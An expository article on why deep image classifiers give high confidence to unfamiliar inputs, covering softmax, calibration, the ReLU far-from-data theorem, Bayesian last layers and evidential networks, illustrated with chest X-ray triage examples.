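# Why deep classifiers are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and whether modelling ignorance explicitly fixes it

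## Class probabilities, unfamiliar inputs and unassigned belief

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, called classes. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn from a large set of pictures that people have labelled. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Each answer comes with a confidence, a number between 0 and 1. In medicine, the obvious use for that number is triage, where the program decides the high-confidence cases and a doctor looks at the rest.

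Triage of this sort fails when the network is confident and wrong, which often happens with pictures unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution or unfamiliar inputs. A network trained to separate healthy lungs from pneumonia will pick one of those two classes for a lung with tuberculosis, and also for a photograph of a cat, sometimes with confidence near 1 for the cat. One proposed remedy, the evidential network, can leave part of its belief unassigned to any class, and a large unassigned part counts as ignorance. It is hard to test whether evidential networks make fewer confident mistakes than simpler methods, partly because "overconfidence" covers several faults with different causes, and partly because almost any system makes fewer mistakes if it passes more cases to the doctor.

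### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to zₙ into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

A chest X-ray classifier with the classes normal, pneumonia and heart failure might produce logits of 4, 1 and 0 for one film. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 58.3, gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The confidence is the largest probability, 0.936.

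The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the probabilities add up to one for any picture. The list has no entry for "none of these", so when a film belongs to no class, the three classes still share the full probability of one. Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Only the differences between logits matter, so −6, −9 and −10 yield the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0. Even if low scores for every class were a sign of an unfamiliar picture, the output could not show it. In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore describe softmax outputs as relative confidence. In one of their examples, a standard network labels a pug "swing" with 94.95% confidence, though the photograph comes from a collection whose makers selected pictures that defeat classifiers. For a common family of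 networks, confidence approaches one as an input moves further from the training data.

### Calibration, ambiguity and unfamiliarity

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80 of every 100 predictions made at 0.8 confidence should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated. One 110-layer network, tested on small photographs in 100 classes, had an average gap of 16.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. They argue that once a network classifies nearly every training picture correctly, training can lower the loss (the penalty it tries to reduce) further only by raising the network's confidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that newer families of networks no longer follow this pattern.

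On some chest X-rays, pneumonia and heart failure look alike, and experts would disagree about the diagnosis. A confidence of 0.5 is then correct, even though half the answers will be wrong, and nothing needs fixing as long as a doctor sees those X-rays. Overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs is a separate problem, and a network can have it even if it is perfectly calibrated on X-rays like those it was trained on.

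Temperature scaling, the standard cure for poor calibration, divides every logit by one number, the temperature, before the softmax step. At a temperature of 2, the probability for the film above drops from 0.936 to 0.736. The top class never changes, and Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits guarantees this. Engineers choose the temperature using labelled cases held back from training. Temperature scaling works very well on familiar data. In the 100-class test, it cut the calibration gap from 16.5 points to 1.3.

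But Guo and colleagues assume that the held-back cases and the later ones come from the same source, and their method applies one temperature to every film. A tuberculosis film with logits 4, 1 and 0 therefore gets the same confidence as the healthy one, 0.736. With only two classes, dividing the logits by a constant cannot change which of two films has the higher confidence, so a clinic that refers the tenth of its films with the lowest confidence refers the same patients with or without temperature scaling.

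With more classes the order can shift a little, and the evidence on whether temperature scaling helps with unfamiliar inputs is mixed. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested networks on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths each. With temperature scaling, calibration error was low under mild distortion but rose sharply as the distortion grew. When they showed house numbers to a network trained on everyday objects, temperature scaling produced the most spread-out probabilities of any method they tried, so it can help. In their test with handwritten digits, though, most methods gave high confidence to images that were not digits. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites later work in which larger models and larger pretraining sets tended to improve both accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar data.

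### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Ovadia and colleagues distinguish two situations. In the first, the image has changed but its true label is still one of the network's classes, so the network may still classify it correctly. An example is pneumonia imaged on another hospital's scanner. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025) gives deployment in a different hospital as a typical source of uncertainty. In the second situation, the true label is not one of the network's classes, so every answer the network can give is wrong.

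Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. Near inputs look like it, for example a rare disease on an ordinary chest X-ray, while far inputs, such as a photograph of a cat, do not. Benchmarks report the two separately. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), for instance, tests a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, using pictures of textures as far inputs and two harder collections as near ones. Near inputs surely matter more in a clinic, which will see patients with diseases missing from the training data but will rarely encounter far inputs, so success on far inputs alone should count for little.

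### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty from what the model has not learned. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare guessing whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone may be equally unsure of both answers, but a dictionary settles only the second. In a classifier, aleatoric uncertainty is high where the classes overlap, and epistemic uncertainty is high where training examples are lacking. Denœux (2026), in *Evidential Machine Learning*, argues that ordinary probabilistic classifiers do not distinguish the two situations.

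The distinction would be useful in a clinic. If a heart recording is truly ambiguous, rereading it helps little, but a new test may help a lot. If the model merely lacks training, a doctor may be able to read the recording without trouble. De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, make this argument but conclude that current methods cannot support it, because estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty rise and fall together. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to represent uncertainty, cites experiments in which aleatoric scores detected unfamiliar inputs better than epistemic scores did, even though epistemic scores are the ones meant to detect them.

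*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small counterexample to the definition, often found in textbooks, of epistemic uncertainty as reducible, meaning that more data removes it. All the training examples come from region 0, and a hidden coin flip fixes the label in region 1. The labels in region 0 are independent of that flip, so a million more examples from region 0 would not reduce the uncertainty about region 1, while a single example from region 1 would remove it. A network trained without tuberculosis films is in much the same position, since more pneumonia films might not help it recognize tuberculosis but tuberculosis films would.

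### Belief that belongs to no class

Suppose one doctor has followed 1,000 patients with a certain kind of shadow on the lung, and 500 of them had cancer. Another doctor has never seen this kind of shadow and guesses 50/50. Both give a probability of 0.5, but the first doctor's 95% interval for the cancer rate is about 0.47 to 0.53, while the second doctor has no evidence about the rate. If both began by treating every cancer rate as equally likely, seeing one new patient with cancer would raise the first doctor's estimate to 0.5005 and the second's to 0.667.

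A single probability distribution cannot distinguish ignorance from knowledge that the outcomes are equally likely. Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace the difficulty to the requirement that probabilities sum to one, so one outcome can lose probability only if another gains it. Complete ignorance then has to be represented by equal probabilities, which also describe a coin known to be fair. The statistician Ronald Fisher, whom they quote, called these "two quite different states of knowledge".

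Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began and Glenn Shafer developed, divides a total mass of one among sets of outcomes, not just single outcomes. The mass on a set is support for the answer being somewhere in that set, and for nothing more specific. The belief in a set is the sum of the masses on all its subsets, including the set itself, and its plausibility is one minus the belief in its complement. Mass on the full set of classes favours none of them, and Denœux interprets it as residual ignorance.

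In *Two Theories of Probability*, Shafer gives the example of a hesitant elderly neighbour who tells him that his house was once the office of a small quarry. Shafer commits 0.2 of his belief to the story. He has no evidence against it, so he commits zero to its denial, and the remaining 0.8 goes to neither. The story has a belief of 0.2 and a plausibility of 1. In ordinary probability, giving the story 0.2 would require giving its denial 0.8.

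Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang built with elements of this theory in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, is the version that matters most for neural networks. An opinion consists of a belief mass for each class and an ignorance mass u, which together add up to one. It also includes base rates, the shares one would assume before any evidence. The ordinary probability of a class is its belief mass plus its base rate times u. The experienced doctor's opinion is about 0.499 for cancer, 0.499 against and 0.002 for u; the newcomer's is 0, 0 and 1. With equal base rates, both give a probability of 0.5, but their values of u still differ. In *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, Jøsang, Cho and Chen call missing evidence vacuity and conflicting evidence dissonance.

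All this provides a way to record ignorance, but it does not make a trained network assign a large u to a tuberculosis film. Whether it does depends on how the network turns an image into evidence, and the evidential network of 2018 introduced its own formulas for that step.

### Simpler rivals and how to compare them

Two older competing methods come up repeatedly. One is the ensemble, a group of networks, usually of the same design, trained separately from different random starting points. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' probabilities, and disagreement among the networks is a sign of uncertainty.

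Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times on the same picture, each time with a random subset of its units switched off. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the estimate of uncertainty.

Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles kept the lowest calibration error under strong distortion, and that five networks gave most of the benefit. Disagreement between the networks is still an imperfect measure of ignorance, because Young proves that under some kinds of training it can shrink to zero while real uncertainty remains.

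Researchers score all these methods with measures such as expected calibration error and the Brier score. To compute expected calibration error, they sort predictions into bins by confidence, then average the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others; lower is better. A program that gave every patient the overall class frequencies would have no calibration error, even though its predictions would be useless for diagnosis. Neither measure works on a disease that was missing from the training classes, because there is no right class to compare with.

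The usual measure for unfamiliar inputs is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random unfamiliar picture above a random familiar one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't determine where to set a threshold, and a clinic needs one to decide which cases to refer to a human. At a given threshold, the referral rate is the share of cases referred, and a confident error is a wrong prediction that is not referred. Varying the threshold produces a risk-coverage curve, where coverage is the share of cases not referred and risk is the error rate on those cases.

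Hofman and colleagues plot nearly the same thing, accuracy against the share of rejected cases. On ImageNet, a single ordinary network was hard to beat, and two evidential methods consistently did worse. The same two were among the weakest at detecting far inputs, a task on which an ensemble clearly beat the single network. ImageNet contains everyday photographs, and results on medical images could differ, but this result is reason enough to require a simple baseline in every comparison.

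Average accuracy can hide a classifier's failures on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a hypothetical screening programme examines 10,000 people. 9,960 are healthy or have a disease the network was trained on, and it classifies 95.0% of them correctly. The other 40 have tuberculosis, which it was not trained on, so it misclassifies all of them. Overall accuracy falls only from 95.0% to 94.6%.

The programme acts without review on any answer with a confidence of at least 0.9. That includes 8,500 familiar cases, 85 of them wrong, and 36 tuberculosis cases, all wrong. Including the tuberculosis cases lowers accuracy among the unreviewed answers only from 99.0% to 98.6%, yet tuberculosis, with 0.4% of the patients, accounts for 30% of the confident errors. AUROC can also mislead here. A score that flags nine in ten tuberculosis cases and one in ten of the others may have an AUROC of 0.9, but it flags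 996 patients without tuberculosis to find 36 with it.

Now let the programme choose its referrals by some other score, and hold their number fixed:

| Score that decides referral | Cases referred | Confident errors, familiar cases | Confident errors, tuberculosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1,464 | 85 | 36 | 121 |
| Alternative score | 1,464 | 95 | 6 | 101 |

The alternative lets through ten more errors on familiar inputs but 20 fewer errors overall. If it had referred 2,500 people, the same drop would be weak evidence in its favour, because a stricter softmax threshold might have achieved the same.

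## The proof that confidence grows with distance from the training data

Softmax has no entry for "none of these", but a network could still express uncertainty about an unfamiliar input by giving every class the same probability. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common kind, instead give almost all the probability to a single class when the input is far enough from the training data.

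### Regions and rays

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below and adds a constant to each sum. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network then sets every negative result to zero and leaves the positive ones unchanged.

For any given input, some of these sums are negative and the rest are positive. ReLU multiplies the negative sums by zero and the positive ones by one. For all inputs with the same pattern of signs, the network therefore computes each logit with the same linear formula, a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant. This divides the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula for each logit. The number of regions is finite because the network has finitely many units. The other standard parts of an image classifier, such as convolutional layers and max pooling, preserve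 this structure.

Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves the point αx along a ray, a straight line that starts at zero and never ends. For an image, this means multiplying every pixel value by the same factor. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region cannot come back to it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

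In that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the list of weights for class k and aₖ is a constant. The lead of class k over class j is

α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

The second term stays fixed while the first grows in proportion to α. The logit of the class with the largest vₖ·x therefore eventually exceeds all the others, by a margin that grows without limit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and it exponentiates them, so the probability of that class tends to 1.

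The theorem's one condition is that no region gives two classes identical weights. Then for almost every input x and any small ε > 0, there is a factor α and a class k such that the network gives class k a probability of at least 1 − ε at the point αx. As α goes to infinity, that probability goes to 1. "Almost every" excludes inputs on which two classes tie exactly for the lead. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak, and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless the network's output is constant.

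The simplest example has one input number x and two classes with logits 0.5x and −0.5x. The lead is |x|, so the top probability is 1/(1 + exp(−|x|)), which is 0.73 at x = 1, 0.993 at x = 5 and 0.99995 at x = 10. If all the training examples lay between −2 and 2, the network would be least confident in the middle of that range and more confident everywhere outside it than anywhere inside it.

Temperature scaling does not prevent the problem, because confidence still approaches 1, only farther from the training data. At a temperature of 2 the lead is x/2, so the network reaches 0.993 confidence at x = 10 instead of x = 5. Hein and colleagues point out that rejecting low-confidence cases does not help either, because the network assigns these inputs high confidence. The argument is about logits, so it is also relevant to an ignorance mass computed from them.

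### Why radial-basis networks escape

An older design, the radial-basis-function network, does not have this fault. Each of its logits is a sum over the training examples. Each example contributes a weight multiplied by exp(−γr²), where r is its distance from the input and γ sets how fast the contribution fades. Far from all the examples, every contribution is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and softmax gives each of K classes a probability of about 1/K.

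Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. Every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With two classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, a distance of 2.5 brings both probabilities within 0.01 of one half. So softmax is not to blame on its own. The growing confidence comes from feeding it logits that keep growing. Hein and colleagues left it as an open problem to find deep networks with a similar guarantee, which some later methods seek by adding a class for the unknown.

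### Training on noise

The theorem does not cover ordinary unfamiliar pictures, so Hein and colleagues tested those separately. They trained networks on the standard collections MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes). Then they showed each network pictures from collections it had not seen.

They also tried to train the overconfidence away. In one version, half of every training batch consisted of blurred noise images, and the loss penalized confidence in any class on them. In a stricter version, a search first changed each noise image's pixels by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the network as confident as possible. The loss then penalized confidence on the resulting images, called adversarial noise.

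The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the mean confidence, followed by the false-positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images that pass a threshold set to let through 95% of the familiar ones.

| Images shown to the CIFAR-10 network | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.80; 78.3% | 0.33; 14.6% | 0.26; 11.8% |
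| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.76; 71.5% | 0.76; 72.0% | 0.76; 71.1% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.74; 66.7% | 0.74; 68.0% | 0.75; 67.7% |
| Noise | 0.83; 81.8% | 0.10; 0% | 0.10; 0% |
| Adversarial noise | 1.00; 100% | 0.99; 98.3% | 0.11; 0.8% |

Training on noise made the network much less overconfident on noise, and also on house numbers, which it had never seen. It did not reduce accuracy on familiar pictures, where the test error was 8.87% with ordinary training and 8.44% with adversarial noise. But it barely helped with the CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much like the training data. The digit network showed a milder version of the same pattern. Adversarial noise training cut its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 0.3% on pictures of clothing, but only from 37.4% to 31.3% on handwritten letters. An ordinary chest X-ray showing a rare disease is more like the letters than the clothing,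 because it closely resembles the training data.

Even far from the data, training with adversarial noise mostly pushed the overconfidence farther out instead of removing it. Hein and colleagues multiplied random images by larger and larger factors until each network reached 99.9% confidence. For CIFAR-10, the median factor rose from 8.1 with ordinary training to 45.3 with adversarial noise, and for CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. For the digits, it rose from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵, which is large enough for any practical purpose but still finite, as the theorem requires.

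### Real images do not lie far out

Pixel brightness has a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled up forever, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Its mechanism can still matter within the permitted range. When they forced the scaled-up random images back into that range, the ordinary networks gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them.

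But an X-ray showing tuberculosis is not a hundred times brighter than a healthy one. Both use the same grey scale, and their raw pixel values may be close. Even a photograph of a cat, though it counts as a far input, need not be far from the training data in the theorem's sense. Confident errors on either image therefore need another explanation.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images by mutating them at random and keeping those that raised a network's confidence in some class. Within 50 generations, a digit classifier gave at least 99.99% confidence to images that looked nothing like digits. A network trained on ImageNet was harder to fool with independently mutated pixels, with a median confidence of about 22% after 20,000 generations. With a method that produces regular patterns, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations.

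Many of the regular patterns contained features of the class the network assigned them to. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the evolutionary algorithm only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not all of its usual features. Removing some copies of a repeated element often lowered the network's confidence slightly. The researchers also retrained the network with such images in a class of their own. On digits, they could still evolve new images that fooled the retrained network, even after many rounds of this process.

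These images come from a deliberate search, so a clinic cannot use them to estimate how often a classifier will make confident errors on ordinary patients. But they show that an image can get high confidence without extreme pixel values, as long as it has the features that separate the known classes.

### Features that miss what is new

Training rewards a network only for telling its classes apart. Suppose a network has learned to separate pneumonia from healthy lungs by detecting hazy patches. It will classify a tuberculosis film with hazy patches as pneumonia. The film may also show a cavity that a radiologist would notice at once, but the network may have no feature for cavities if training never required it to detect them.

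*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that methods based on logits detect new kinds of object by the absence of familiar features, not by the presence of new ones, so a new object escapes detection if it has enough familiar features. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) adds that the network may contain some signs that an object is unknown but lose them in the last step, where small weights shrink certain features to help separate the known classes. The COSTARR method therefore uses the features from both before and after that step. It beat earlier methods across several network designs, and removing either set of features made it worse, which supports the idea.

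In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats'. A score based on distance from the training examples in this feature space separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

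### Why softmax confidence still works fairly well

Softmax confidence can still help detect unfamiliar inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used the top softmax probability of an unmodified network as a detector, which is the baseline that later methods have to beat. Across the paper's image tests, mean confidence on unfamiliar pictures ranged from 0.56 to 0.92, which is far too high for pictures that belong to no class. The AUROC still ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, because confidence was usually even higher on familiar pictures and the detector relies only on that difference.

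Their networks used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that the theorem does not strictly cover, but ReLU networks behave in much the same way. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 0.85 for house numbers, yet it failed to flag 78.3% of them at the threshold used in the table. The baseline also did poorly on inputs close to the training data. A network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text had a mean confidence of 0.93 on weblogs, and the AUROC was only 0.61.

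*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reviewed tests in which methods designed to capture uncertainty typically scored only 0.01 to 0.05 higher in AUROC than the softmax confidence baseline. The paper gives two reasons why the baseline does so well even though the theory predicts high confidence far from the training data.

One is the way training arranges the classes in the last layer. Training tends to space their directions evenly and as far apart as possible, which leaves a large zone of low confidence between them. To test whether this matters, Pearce and colleagues trained networks on three kinds of digit and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. With the even arrangement, the AUROC was about 0.99. When they froze the last layer in lopsided or crowded arrangements, accuracy on the digits stayed above 99%, but the AUROC fell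 to between 0.70 and 0.74.

The other reason is that a deep network filters for the features that distinguish its classes. Most unfamiliar pictures have few of these features, or have them in unusual combinations, so they produce weaker signals in the last layer. Weaker signals mean smaller logits and lower confidence, as if the softmax temperature had been raised for that picture alone. Pearce and colleagues fed a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns, and the ones it classified most confidently all looked somewhat like digits. Brightening a picture, as in the theorem, strengthens every signal, so the filter no longer keeps confidence low. But Pearce and colleagues question whether a digit with magnified pixel values should count as unfamiliar.

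They then estimated why softmax confidence fails when it does. They trained networks on each of five image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar inputs. On average, the softmax score fell 11.6 points short of a perfect AUROC of 100. They attribute 7.4 of those points to overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar pictures look alike in the last layer, as the cats and dogs did. The other 4.2 points combine confident extrapolation, the theorem's mechanism, with confusion between unfamiliar pictures and ambiguous familiar ones. So even on inputs fairly far from the training data, extrapolation accounts for little more than a third of the shortfall, and probably less. The split is rough, because anything their estimate of the familiar region missed counts as overlap.

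Networks first trained on ImageNet and then adapted to a new task did much better, with an average AUROC of 0.995 for the softmax score. But the unfamiliar pictures in these tests came from unrelated collections, such as flowers for a network trained on satellite images. Pearce and colleagues warn that softmax confidence may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar data. Inputs that resemble the training data more closely are the most likely case.

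### Other uncertainty scores

The theorem is more relevant to patient records than to medical images, because a record may include blood test values, which have no fixed maximum in the way a pixel does. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) studied what happens to four popular uncertainty scores when one such value grows and the others stay fixed. One score is the top softmax probability, and the other three apply to groups of networks, such as ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout: the variance of the class probabilities, the entropy of the average prediction (how spread out it is), and mutual information, which is the part of that entropy due to disagreement among the networks.

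They proved that all four converge to a fixed value as the input moves out. As in the original proof, the input eventually stays in one region of each network. There the logits go to plus or minus infinity and the probabilities converge, so any score computed from those probabilities converges too. The proof requires every weight in that region's formula to be nonzero. This condition fails, for example, when the input moves parallel to a boundary between classes.

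Ulmer and Cinà prove that a single network's score approaches full confidence, provided no two classes give the changing feature the same weight. For an ensemble, they prove only that the score approaches a fixed value, which is not necessarily wrong. If two networks each approach a probability of 1 for different classes, their average approaches 0.5 for both, and a clinic would rightly refer the patient. If they approach 1 for the same class, the ensemble is as overconfident as its members.

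Ulmer and Cinà's experiments on a toy data set of two interlocking crescents of points fit this reading. An ordinary ensemble had large open areas of constant certainty far from the data, while an ensemble trained to make its members differ had fewer. They conclude that these methods cannot detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. Their theorem supports the slightly weaker claim that uncertainty does not keep growing with distance from the data. Whether the score is good enough depends on how much the networks happen to disagree.

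### What a Bayesian last layer repairs

Ordinary training ends with a single value for each weight, although other values might fit the data nearly as well. A Bayesian network keeps a distribution over weights and averages its predictions over that distribution. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) showed that doing this for the last layer alone is enough to change the result far from the data.

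Their main tool, the Laplace approximation, places a bell curve around each trained value. The curve is narrow where a small change to the weights would make the fit much worse, and wide where it would hardly matter. It requires no retraining. With two classes, the confidence is roughly

σ( |m| / √(1 + πv/8) )

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), m is the average lead of one class over the other, and v is the variance of that lead. Far from the data, m grows in proportion to distance, but v grows with the square of distance, so its square root keeps pace with m. The fraction settles at a constant and the confidence stays below 1.

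In the earlier example, suppose the lead is wx instead of x, where the weight w has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The confidence is then 0.70 at x = 1, 0.82 at x = 5 and 0.83 at x = 10, and it never rises above about 0.83. But it still rises with distance, so the ranking of inputs by confidence and the choice of whom to refer do not change in this example, as with temperature scaling on two classes. In a real network, the variance can be larger in directions that the training data do not cover, which can change the ranking.

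In Kristiadi and colleagues' tests, a Bayesian last layer reduced overconfidence far from the training data. They trained a network on the two CIFAR-10 classes hardest to tell apart, then showed it noise images with every pixel multiplied by 100. The plain network had a mean confidence of 0.99 on these images, higher than on real photographs, and an AUROC of 0.11, far worse than guessing. With the Bayesian last layer, confidence fell to 0.51 and the AUROC rose to 0.995. But they had chosen the width of the bell curves partly to give low confidence on noise, so this test favoured their method.

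The proof covers only two classes, and ten-class networks gave mixed results. Confidence on noise multiplied by 2,000 dropped from 0.99 to 0.17 for the CIFAR-10 network but stayed at 0.999 for the digit network.

The gain on real unfamiliar pictures was small. When a CIFAR-10 network was shown house numbers, the Bayesian layer lowered its mean confidence from 0.63 to 0.46 but raised the AUROC only from 0.958 to 0.964. Hein and colleagues' ordinary network scored 0.850 on the same pair of datasets, so the two plain networks differed by much more than the Bayesian layer added. Confidence on familiar pictures also fell, from 0.97 to 0.93. With a fixed threshold, some of the reduction in confident errors would therefore come simply from referring more people.

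Confidence that levels off below 1 can still be too high. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), a follow-up by the same three researchers, adds a source of variance that grows with the cube of distance. The square root in the formula then grows faster than the lead, so every class ends up with the same probability, however many classes there are. The basic version keeps the added variance negligible near the training data to preserve good predictions, so it can do little about an unfamiliar input that lies near that data, such as an unfamiliar disease.

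### Whether classifiers answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that no change to the score can fix this, because the confidence of a classifier trained only on known classes measures how strongly it favours one of those classes over the others, not whether the picture belongs to any of them. Familiar pictures can get low confidence because they are ambiguous, like X-rays that could show pneumonia or heart failure. When Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs that fit several labels with photographs from untrained classes, scores based on logits had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Unfamiliar pictures can also get high confidence. In tests of 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with thresholds on these scores set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures were also accepted on average.

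To find out how much a better score could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a detector on the network's features for both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, labelled as such. Even this detector made mistakes on hard cases, and they call the remaining error irreducible. The error shrank only slowly as the networks grew, and was still above 5% for the largest, which was trained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is a bit strong, since the detector was linear and a more flexible one might do better. But ordinary methods, which aren't trained on the unfamiliar pictures, did much worse than even the linear detector.

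Some apparent failures also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose makers had put one of the trained classes in the unfamiliar set. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this as complementing Li and colleagues' argument rather than refuting it, because the gap they describe also appears on benchmarks without such errors.

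They object that Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the weights, which shrinks as training data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs do not become any rarer. In the example with the weight w, cutting its variance from 1 to 0.01 would raise the ceiling on confidence from 0.83 to 0.9999999. Li and colleagues put a Bayesian last layer on a network that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the network's ability to detect unfamiliar pictures fell towards that of an ordinary network.

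Training on unfamiliar examples can make a network less accurate on altered pictures of the classes it knows. Hein and colleagues trained on noise and lost no accuracy on familiar pictures. Li and colleagues used real photographs as the unfamiliar examples, then tested the network on altered pictures of its own classes. It detected most kinds of new object better than before, but its accuracy on the altered pictures was more than 10% lower. The equivalent in a hospital would be a network that refers more tuberculosis cases but misreads more pneumonia when the films come from a new scanner.

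## The evidential network of 2018

Like an ordinary classifier, an evidential network trains only on familiar pictures, but it treats its last-layer scores as amounts of evidence. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) drops softmax and uses the theory behind subjective logic to convert those scores into belief masses and an ignorance mass.

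### From logits to an ignorance mass

The network can have any ordinary design. It produces one logit per class, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. What remains is the evidence eₖ for each class k, which is zero or positive. With K classes, the other quantities follow by simple arithmetic:

αₖ = eₖ + 1

S = Σ αₖ

bₖ = eₖ / S

u = K / S

pₖ = αₖ / S

Here bₖ is the belief mass of class k, u is the ignorance mass and pₖ is the predicted probability. Each class gets one extra unit on top of its evidence, so S is the total evidence plus K. The beliefs and the ignorance mass therefore always add up to one:

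Σ bₖ + u = (Σ eₖ + K) / S = S / S = 1

The probability pₖ also equals bₖ + u/K, so the ignorance mass is shared equally among the K classes. This is the rule of subjective logic with equal base rates.

Three cases with three classes show how the numbers behave:

| Evidence | S | Belief masses | Ignorance u | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 93 | 0.32, 0.32, 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
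| 9, 0, 0 | 12 | 0.75, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.83, 0.08, 0.08 |

The first two cases have the same probabilities, so a softmax classifier would give the same output for both. The value of u differs because one film has no evidence and the other has plenty of evidence for every class.

Unlike softmax, these formulas depend on the overall level of the logits. The logits 4, 1 and 0 from the chest X-ray example give S = 8, u = 0.375 and a top probability of 0.625. Softmax gives the same probabilities for −6, −9 and −10 as for 4, 1 and 0, but these formulas turn −6, −9 and −10 into zero evidence and u = 1.

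### A distribution over probabilities

The numbers αₖ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a density to every possible set of class probabilities. If all the parameters are 1, the distribution is flat, so every set of probabilities is equally plausible. Larger parameters concentrate it around its mean, which is pₖ for class k. In the first two cases in the table, each class has a mean probability of one third, but the standard deviation is 0.24 with no evidence and 0.05 with 30 units per class.

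The same formulas give the opinions of both the experienced doctor, who has evidence of 500 for each of two classes, and the newcomer, who has none. A doctor's evidence is a count of patients, but the network's is only the output of its last layer, on a scale set by training, so evidence of 30 for pneumonia does not mean that the training data contained 30 similar films.

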